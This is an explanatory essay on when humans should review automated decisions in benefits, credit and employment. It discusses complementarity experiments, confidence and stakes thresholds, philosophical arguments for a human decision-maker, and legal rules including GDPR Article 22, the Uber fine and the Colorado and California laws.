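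Choosing which decisions a human must see requires information about individual cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) cites a proof that a rule based only on each party's overall accuracy generally can't make the two together outperform the better one alone. An agency that knows only that its software is right 94% of the time and its caseworkers 88% has no basis for choosing the claims on which a caseworker should overrule the software.

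Past decisions can mislead the model, however, because people may behave differently once they receive a different mix of cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) addresses this problem by measuring V(x), the share of statements people classify correctly when they see an AI's estimate, x, of the probability that a statement is true. The AI alone would be right with probability x if it answered "true" and 1 − x if it answered "false", so it should decide alone whenever the larger of these exceeds V(x).

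In one experiment, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements taken from Wikipedia, with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, estimating the chance that each was true. Unlike the AI, people could search the web. When the AI put the chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment helped. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by accepting its answer. The best policy was to automate those confident cases and give people the rest.

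The researchers predicted that this policy would be right 75.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 73.5% for people who saw the AI's estimate on every statement. They then tested five policies on new participants, and every result was within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from deciding whether the AI or a person should answer, and showing people the AI's estimate on the cases sent to them made almost no difference.

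Human review adds less as the software improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one. But this policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The reviewers were members of the public checking facts, and a caseworker who can ask for a claimant's documents has more to add. Still, the estimate shows that a rule can identify cases worth sending to a person even when its total benefit is tiny.

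### When doubtful cases are hard for people too

Cases that are hard for software may also be hard for its reviewers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online on difficult questions, including science problems, long reading passages and conversations that might contain deception. On the main test set, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from several people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that could easily be due to chance.

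The gain could have been larger, because people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of all the questions. The confidence scores didn't identify those questions well enough. On the deception questions, they were no better than chance at showing where the AI was wrong.

The researchers also looked at 122 questions on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 37.7% of these, and people working alone were right on 28.4%. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their score to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. This help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

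So the help mostly led people to adopt the AI's correct answers, which is of little use if the purpose of review is to catch its mistakes. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done better. But the result suggests that a reviewer who performs well on ordinary files may not perform as well on a queue of doubtful ones. Suppose the 1,000 unsure decisions in the earlier example are hard enough that the reviewer's catch rate falls to 15% and their false override rate rises to 5%. They would correct 30 decisions and spoil 40, so selective review would add 10 errors overall.

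A queue of doubtful cases also has advantages. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, so a confidence rule removes the files that reviewers are most likely to skim. A reviewer who knows that one file in five is wrong also has good reason to intervene more readily than one who expects one in fifty. Because some of these effects improve review and others worsen it, the agency should measure the catch rate and false override rate on the cases it sends for review.

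The agency must also decide whether those reviewers should see the machine's answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who count shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did. If the person and the AI rely on mostly different information, seeing the AI's output always helps. If their information partly overlaps, seeing a weak AI's output does harm, so the agency should withhold it, but a strong enough AI's output is still worth showing.

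### Showing reviewers where to look

A rule can also direct reviewers to a particular part of a file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* compares two ways of choosing food-benefit cases for a second check before payment. In one, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest files. In the other, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

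The simulation used official 2024 audit data for 27 jurisdictions with payment error rates of at least 6%, the level at which a new federal law will make states pay part of the cost of benefits. Risk scores alone could bring 25 of them below that level, and AI flags alone could bring down 19. Flags were less effective in some states because an AI can't find a discrepancy if the applicant never mentioned a second job. Combining the two, with reviewers checking the flags first and then searching unflagged files, worked in 26. Where risk scores alone also worked, they typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

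Much of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are real. It also assumes that reviewers take five minutes to check a flag and have an 80% chance of correcting a real error, but take ten minutes to search one part of a file and have a 50% chance of correcting an error there. On those figures, an hour of checking flags corrects nearly eight errors, while an hour of searching corrects an average of 0.6 if one part in five contains an error. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when the assumptions changed, but nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag these errors so reliably. The simulation also counts the five minutes lost to a false flag but not the risk that the flag persuades a reviewer to change a correct payment.

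In this study, caseworkers made the original decisions and the AI checked them. An agency could check software the same way, but the system raising the flags would need to make different mistakes from the software it checks. If both systems treat every deposit as income, neither will flag the woman's loan from her neighbour.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Her case shows the main weakness of a confidence rule, because nothing about a deposit that really did arrive would lower the software's confidence. In the two-group example, 90 of the 290 errors are in the confident group, where nobody sees them. In the hospital-records study, if Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the test cases as on the earlier ones, no clinician would have reviewed about two-fifths of its errors.

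High-confidence errors may also be concentrated in one group. If software makes wrong decisions with high confidence about everyone who shares a bank account with a relative, a rule that sends only low-confidence decisions to reviewers will miss the whole group. A small change to the threshold won't help them. Checking a random sample of the decisions that skipped review can reveal the pattern, and the agency can then fix the software or send every shared-account case to a person. Claimants also need a way to ask for review.

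Thresholds also stop working as conditions change. A software update might make scores more extreme but no more accurate, cutting the share of cases sent to reviewers from 30% to 10% although nobody decided to review less. A recession could bring in claimants unlike those the agency tested the rule on. Managers may raise the threshold for review because the queue is too long, so that staffing levels rather than the harm calculation determine who gets a human reviewer.

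Even without such changes, a threshold that looks good on past cases may fail on new ones. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that only just met a target on the first half of their data, 46% of those thresholds passed the statistical test on the second half, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points above the target. They also recommend testing again after any material change to the software or to the kinds of cases it handles. An agency could likewise set its threshold with a margin, record who may change it, and check a fresh sample of unreviewed decisions after every update.

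### Assigning review by stakes

A rule that ignores a system's confidence doesn't exempt wrong decisions from human review just because the system was confident in them. Canada's federal government uses such a rule, basing the amount of human involvement on how much a decision could affect people. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, they cover effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, as well as how long those effects last and whether they are reversible.

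The resulting score puts the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no effect, and any effect is usually brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate, short-term effects. The effects of Level III decisions can be hard to reverse, and those of Level IV decisions are often permanent. In the directive's 2023 text, software could make Level I and II decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people had to be able to intervene at specific points in the process, and a person had to make the final decision.

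The government amended the directive in June 2025 to make systems more transparent, hold senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive still has four levels. It also applies where software only assists an official, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department can't avoid the assessment by having a person make the final decision.

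A department can apply this rule before it has any data on errors, and outsiders can check whether it has complied. But the rule sets one level for the whole system. A grant system at Level II could therefore refuse a claimant without a person looking at her file, even if she would lose her home after a month without money. At Level III, a person would have to decide every claim, including the many on which the software is almost always right. In the two-group example, this would result in 368 errors, compared with 226 if people reviewed only the uncertain cases.

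High stakes also don't guarantee that review is worthwhile. If a missed error costs £50,000 and a needless override costs £50, then under the threshold formula, any decision with more than a 0.02% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing. But if a needless override costs as much as a missed error, the threshold rises to about 4.8%, however high the stakes. Decisions about taking a child into care are closer to the second case, because wrongly removing a child and wrongly leaving one at home can both do lasting damage.

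A department that must have a person review every case can still use the system's confidence to decide how much attention each case gets. The Swedish trial did this by having one radiologist read every woman's scans and a second radiologist also read those with the highest scores. A benefits agency could have a caseworker briefly check each refusal and send the doubtful ones to a second caseworker who has time to phone the claimant.

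## Reasons for a human that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose an agency's software wrongly refuses only one claim in a thousand, and trials show that no reviewer can improve on that. Accuracy then gives no reason to add a reviewer, but many lawyers and philosophers think the agency might still owe the people it refuses some human involvement, because those people have an interest in being heard or in having somebody answer for the decision. Some of these arguments imply that a person must be involved in every case, while for others it would be enough if a person heard appeals or the software gave better reasons.

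### Being heard and given reasons

One argument comes from due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the government takes something important from a person. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) applies it to automated decisions. An agency that stops someone's benefits owes them notice and a chance to answer. They can't answer if the agency conceals its reasons, and answering is pointless if the hearing officer presumes that the computer is right. Holding a hearing under these conditions doesn't satisfy due process.

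Benefit systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Some people whom software wrongly identified as owing child support never received notice and lost their cases by default. Expert testimony could help a hearing officer question the software, but Citron expects courts to rule it out because they usually weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit. If an expert charged $20,000 and a claimant stood to gain $500, a court would probably refuse the testimony, even though the same fault might affect a thousand claimants who together would gain $500,000.

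This argument supports requiring records, notice and a hearing officer willing to disagree with the computer, but not requiring a person to make the first decision.

The claimant also needs the right kind of reasons. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) starts from the idea that law should let people plan their lives around known rules. They can do that only if officials follow the rules, and they can check whether officials do so only if they are given the reasons that led to each decision. A decision that matches the law therefore still falls short if the law played no part in producing it. Tasioulas compares such a decision to the output of software that was mostly right in telling wolves from huskies, but did it by detecting snow in the picture.

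By this standard, an ordinary person must be able to obtain and understand the explanation, which must also justify the decision and give its actual cause. Telling a claimant "Your claim scored 0.75" doesn't justify the decision. South Africa's grant software could provide a justification without human help by printing "Your deposits came to R700 and the limit is R624." Tasioulas accepts that programs built from rules in ordinary language might meet this part of his concern.

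Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee genuine reasons. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and other evidence, with a human referee to sign or revise each draft. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee could hardly read a transcript in that time, so the claimant would get the AI's reasons, signed by a human.

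The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the fullest case against a general right to a human in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that software does embody reasons, because its designers had reasons for choosing its data and goals. But those reasons support a rule in general, and don't explain why a particular claimant should have to pay money back under it.

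### Cases that no rule foresaw

Suppose a charity pays R3,000 into a woman's account for her child's funeral. The software counts it as income because nobody thought to write an exception. A caseworker could consider what the income limit is for and see that this money won't go towards food.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. Software generalizes, either from data or through rules written in advance, so if people are owed individual justice, a human has to judge their case. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, draws a similar contrast between law, which has traditionally gained credibility by examining the individual, and algorithms, whose authority comes from data about populations. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that relying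 on what is easy to count can change the decision itself. For example, a decision about whether a family is coping might become one about how many appointments it missed.

Huq replies that people generalize too, and that software can use individual evidence. He sees a possible difference when a decision blames somebody for a past act. Suppose 95% of the claimants in one building have lied about living alone. That figure could justify visiting everyone there. But stopping one woman's grant because of it would punish her whether or not she had lied, so she would have no reason to be honest. Huq treats this loss of deterrence as the government's problem, not hers. That seems too narrow, since an honest woman has her own complaint if the agency calls her a liar because of her neighbours. She needs a decision based on evidence about herself, but it doesn't have to come from a human.

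The law also limits what a human can do. If it excludes everyone who receives more than R624, with no exceptions, a caseworker cannot legally ignore the funeral money, so sending her the file achieves nothing. Individual justice requires a human only where the law leaves room for judgment, for example by letting officials disregard income in exceptional circumstances. Huq and Binns disagree less on this than they first appear to, because Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element and defends them mainly for large numbers of similar decisions with plenty of past data.

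Binns warns that officials who have room for judgment may apply it unevenly. Huq gives an example from American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. An agency that lets caseworkers make exceptions should at least record who gets them.

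The claim that only humans can judge an unforeseen case is weaker now than when Huq and Binns wrote. A current language model can read the mother's letter and discuss what the income limit is for. Binns could reply that the model is still generalizing from earlier text, but the mother may not care about that if the answer is humane and well argued. If software can do something close to judging, the argument for a human reviewer has to rest on who ought to judge.

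### Someone to answer for the decision

Plato's *Laws* contrasts doctors who prescribe by trial and error and explain nothing with doctors who listen to the patient, explain the illness and give no treatment without consent. Tasioulas uses the comparison to argue that how officials reach a decision matters in itself.

Unlike software, a judge can commit herself to following the law and to a particular ruling as the right application of it, so the losing side can hold her responsible. If having a decision-maker who answers for the decision is valuable in itself, people lose something when software judges them, even correctly. Tasioulas notes that people often want their day in court even when they expect to lose. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human to an algorithm even when they know the human might make more errors, though she would choose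 the algorithm herself.

One objection is that somebody always chose to use the software and can answer for it. Tasioulas replies that this is a different kind of responsibility. A minister can defend the grant software in parliament without having heard of the woman it refused. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh objects that a judge's sense of responsibility is only a means to fair and sound results, so software that produced better results wouldn't need it.

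Tasioulas leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for this value. It probably matters most when a decision condemns someone or takes away their liberty. His argument concerns judges, and it is weaker for benefits officials. Many claimants never learn the name of the official who refused them, so they may lose little of this value if the decision is automated.

Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. A hurried interview with an official who dislikes you can be more humiliating than an online form. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot say they don't feel judged, and welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might prefer software for the same reason. This is a good argument against forcing anyone to see an official, but it doesn't resolve Tasioulas's concern, because a claimant can be comfortable with a system and still have nobody to hold responsible. An agency could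 respect both concerns by offering a human decision to anyone who asks for one.

### The power to contest

Testing software as a whole does not help a person it has already judged wrongly. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) therefore calls for both regulatory testing of scoring systems and a meaningful chance for individuals to challenge their scores. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) likewise proposes an individual right, modelled on due process, alongside the system-wide rules that recent American proposals favoured. The case for such a right is that general checks will always miss some errors, and the affected person often knows something that would expose them, so she needs the power to make somebody reconsider.

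Huq tests this argument on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. No one found the mistake until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq objects that a right to human review would also attract people whom the software had refused correctly, and that reviewers can't easily tell the two groups apart. He expects money and know-how to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of their cases.

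Suppose software refuses 10,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 600 of those rightly refused. A reviewer who allows 90% of the justified appeals and 10% of the unjustified ones corrects 54 decisions and wrongly reverses 60, so the number of errors rises from 200 to 206. The appeals are still well worth having if a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful award, but not if the two are equally harmful.

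Huq would rather spend the money on testing and improving the software, which also helps people who never complain. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by software that meets the industry's common standards and doesn't rely on flawed training data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

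Huq gives good reasons not to rely on appeals alone, but those reasons don't justify abolishing appeals. He accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose faults in the system. The software that refused Catherine Taylor was usually right, but that would have been little comfort to her. Software could settle some appeals by itself, for instance by checking a date of birth and finding that a record belongs to somebody else. Others need a person who can weigh evidence the software was never built to consider, such as a neighbour's letter about a loan. An appeal also comes too late for a family that would be on the street within a week, so the agency has to hear from them before the refusal takes effect.

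### What people want

A legislature might require a human simply because voters want one. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the criteria that advocates and lawmakers have used to justify new human rights, and applies those criteria to the right to a human decision. Such preferences can be strong enough to outweigh accuracy. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and, under pressure from the community, went back to human decisions, which had a far lower success rate. Research cited in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* found that people consider algorithms' decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find it dehumanizing to have an algorithm evaluate them.

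Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured acceptance and accuracy in the same experiment. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants chose to get each set of estimates from either a statistical model or another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimates unchanged, while others could adjust them.

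Participants who couldn't adjust the model's estimates chose to use the model 66% of the time. Letting people adjust the estimates raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their answers. It also made the answers slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst estimates. They had no feedback and no facts that the model lacked, so they had little chance of recognizing a bad estimate. Even so, they strongly supported human monitoring of important automated decisions, with an average rating of 75 on a scale where 100 meant always.

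These results are good evidence that giving people control over software makes them more willing to use it, but somewhat less accurate. They are weaker evidence about claimants, because the participants were making the predictions, and the students whose scores they predicted had no say. A caseworker may be happier with software she can override, but the claimant cares about whether she gets a hearing.

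To find out what claimants think, an agency could use the method in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, which studied how fair people consider government decisions, using short scenarios about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. The scenarios covered four levels of human involvement, from full human discretion to full automation. The agency should tell participants the error rate of each arrangement, because someone who assumes that humans make fewer mistakes may prefer a human only for the sake of accuracy. It should also repeat the survey, since The Regulatory Review suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

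### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator's disgrace similarly protects the system and the organization behind it. Clark's *Humans in the Loop*, a summary of a legal paper on the subject, gives the example of someone who has to take over a self-driving car moments before it crashes.

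If a caseworker has ninety seconds per file, she reviews about 300 files a day, or 66,000 a year. If 2% of the software's decisions are wrong and she catches a tenth of those errors, she will approve nearly 1,200 wrong decisions a year. Anyone who later investigates one of them will have more time and will easily find what she missed.

Software design can make this worse. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes research in which people relied increasingly on systems that gave them direct answers, and then had trouble noticing even obvious errors. An agency that builds its software for speed could therefore discipline reviewers for carelessness that the software caused.

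The argument from answerability also fails when the reviewer is nominal. The claimant is given the name of someone who never judged her case and could hardly have decided otherwise. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, says that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their own judgment in the time they have. An agency that can't provide this would do better to name the manager who chose the software as the person responsible, because that manager had a choice. This would still give the claimant less than Tasioulas wants.

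### Benchmarks other than the error rate

An agency can measure several of these interests. To check whether claimants are heard, it can track the number of days between a refusal and a conversation with somebody who can reverse it, and the share of claimants who have that conversation before their money stops. To test its reasons, it can show refusal letters to claimants and ask what evidence would change the decision. It can also test whether the stated reason was the real one. If a letter gives a R700 deposit as the reason, removing the deposit and running the claim again should produce an award, unless the letter left something out.

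The most useful measure of the power to contest is the share of wrongly refused claimants who get their money. In the example of 10,000 refusals, only 54 of 200 did, or 27%, mainly because most of them never appealed. An agency could estimate this share from a random sample of refusals to see whether a simpler form or a telephone line raised it.

Answerability and moral judgment would still be reasons for a human reviewer if the software never made a factual mistake. A legislature may decide that nobody should go to prison or lose custody of a child unless a person has judged the case and will answer for the result. Cutting the software's error rate from 2% to 0.2% would not be a reason to change that rule. Tasioulas's argument doesn't settle which decisions deserve this protection, so legislatures have to choose.

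Anyone deciding whether to require human review for the sake of dignity should know how many mistakes it would add. If the software gets 2% of decisions wrong, requiring the reviewer from the earlier examples in every case would add 116 mistakes per 10,000 decisions. If the agency offered the review instead, and 5% of people accepted, it would add about six, assuming their cases were no harder than the rest.

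## What the law requires of the reviewer

A legislature that requires a human reviewer, whether for accuracy or for dignity, has to define what counts as one. Otherwise an agency could give a caseworker ninety seconds to check the decision to refuse the woman who borrowed R700, withhold the bank statement, and call the result a human decision.

Most laws list what the reviewer must have, such as the authority to change the decision and access to the evidence. These requirements can matter both during the original decision and after it. If a qualified person took a real part in the original decision, the rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. If software decided alone, the person affected may have a right to ask for a human review.

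### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing somebody a loan or stopping their benefits would normally qualify.

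The three exceptions are when a decision by software alone is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorizes it, and when the person explicitly consents to it. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

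The article doesn't define human involvement, but Europe's privacy regulators did in guidelines they adopted in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A "token gesture" is not enough. If staff routinely apply a computer-generated profile without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The regulators also tell organizations to record how much people are involved, and at what stage.

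The caseworker with ninety seconds and no bank statement would fail this test, because she can't consider the relevant data. A caseworker who reads the whole file and agrees with the software every time is harder to classify. She may have no influence on the results, or the software may have been right in every case she saw.

### The Uber fine

Dutch regulators applied Article 22 to Uber in 2026, in a case that began with French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customers' ratings. If it flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were blocked.

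The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization, brought the complaints of 171 drivers to the French privacy regulator, the CNIL. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the collective complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority led the investigation, with the CNIL's cooperation, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for breaking the ban on solely automated decisions and not telling drivers enough about how it made them. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

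The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover and 46% of the legal maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority has not published the number of drivers affected or divided the fine between the two violations, so the amount attributable to the missing reviewer is not public. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for poor information and €290 million in 2024 for unlawful data transfers. Uber is contesting all three fines. Large GDPR fines are often contested or annulled, and PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found this was true of close to 40% of the total announced so far.

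Uber replied that the authority had examined policies the company dropped years ago, and that it now uses human reviews and lets drivers appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). This may affect the size of the fine, but it isn't a defence of what the software did between 2018 and 2022.

The case shows little about how good a reviewer has to be, because Uber had none. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. The finding did not depend on the software's accuracy, so Uber would have broken the rule even if it had been right about every driver it blocked.

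Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". In draft guidance in March 2025, the authority set a higher standard than looking, under which reviewers must have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers whom Uber had dismissed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed these cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. A company that employs reviewers can therefore still lose under Article 22, at least when it can't show that they did much.

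### When somebody else relies on the score

Sometimes one organization produces a score and another makes the decision. In a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might have no right to learn how the bureau produced the score, because the bank didn't know and the bureau would have no duty to tell her.

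The ruling didn't attach a percentage to "strongly", and a percentage might not have helped. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. One refuses them automatically, except for five who know the branch manager. The other reads everyone's payslips and concludes that 95 can't afford the loan. Both banks follow the score equally often, but only the first relies on it for nearly all its refusals. A regulator would have to find out what else the loan officers looked at to tell the two banks apart.

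Regulators and courts have since used Article 22 against other credit checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's privacy regulator ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

The EDPS recommends a similar approach within a single organization. If staff rely heavily on software recommendations, the organization should presume that the process is automated and oversee it accordingly. One of the EDPS's examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

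### Changes to the European rules

In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. An organization could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. PPC Land points out that this text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. Uber could have argued that automatic deactivation was necessary for its contracts with drivers, and the authority could not have rejected that argument simply because staff were able to do the job. Drivers would still have had the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

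The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, which include screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing benefit claims. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

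The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The Digital Omnibus proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak protection, because a caseworker can know that people trust machines too much and still approve the next file too quickly. Article 26 doesn't mention time, so unless a regulator reads it into "support", an employer could appoint a well-trained, senior overseer and give her 300 files a day.

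### Britain's two tests

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it in February 2026. Organizations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, though stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

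Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using automated analysis to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as with a fraud score. The article doesn't list the skills or powers a reviewer needs. Ministers can specify in regulations what is or isn't meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance that includes suggestions for testing reviewers.

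Public bodies also have an older and more general duty to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to find the relevant information. Lord Diplock set out this test in a 1976 case about whether the education secretary could overrule Tameside council's plans for its schools, and courts now apply it to officials generally.

This duty fits the case of the borrowed R700 well. If a British official had discretion over a grant and refused it because a computer had counted a deposit as income, a court could ask why nobody had phoned the claimant. But judges leave officials a lot of room to decide how much to investigate, and usually step in only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries sufficient. The duty also doesn't apply to private companies, so an Uber driver couldn't rely on it.

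British judges have also refused to treat a human check as a substitute for testing the software. South Wales Police used facial recognition in public places, and an officer checked each match before anyone approached the person. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that this check didn't satisfy the force's legal duty to consider discrimination. The force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, and people also misidentify faces.

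### California's way out and Colorado's presumption

California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only if technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, the test for human involvement is that the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside other information relevant to the case, and have the authority to decide differently as a result.

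A company whose reviewers meet this test is exempt from the regulations, because its software no longer counts as automated decision-making technology. Otherwise, it must tell people about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. This gives companies a reason to employ reviewers who meet the test, but also to overstate what weaker reviewers do. A separate California law, Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, limits employers' reliance on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers.

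Colorado's law, also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers more systems than California's. It applies to software that guides or assists a decision as well as software that makes one, provided the output "materially influences" the result, meaning that it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. It also covers organizations of every size, including nonprofits, while California exempts smaller businesses.

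The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets a person ask for "meaningful human review" of an unfavourable decision, and the organization must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill defines this review in unusual detail. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and training in how to review it. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its important limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The organization doesn't have to give her source code or trade secrets.

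For the woman with the loan, the "primary evidence" would include the bank statement and, if she sends one, a letter from her neighbour. A reviewer who sees only "deposits: R700" is checking the software's summary instead of that evidence.

The law still leaves out people whom European law protects. Its employment provisions cover only jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so a driver whom Uber treats as an independent contractor would probably have no claim. It also excludes some activities related to fraud prevention.

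Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that affect how employers use software to assess applicants. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, if an employer reviews a software-generated score, ranking or recommendation about an applicant before or during the decision, Colorado presumes that the output materially influenced the decision unless the employer shows otherwise.

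In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. A manager can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output. It can also show that she had the necessary authority, expertise and time, or that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output.

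That last kind of evidence has the same weakness as the override rate, because it doesn't show whether the disagreement was justified. A recruiter who carefully checks fifty files and finds the software right every time has no disagreement to show. An August draft in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had a related problem, because it included a question about whether the decision matched the output. Its questions about primary evidence and independent judgement were more useful.

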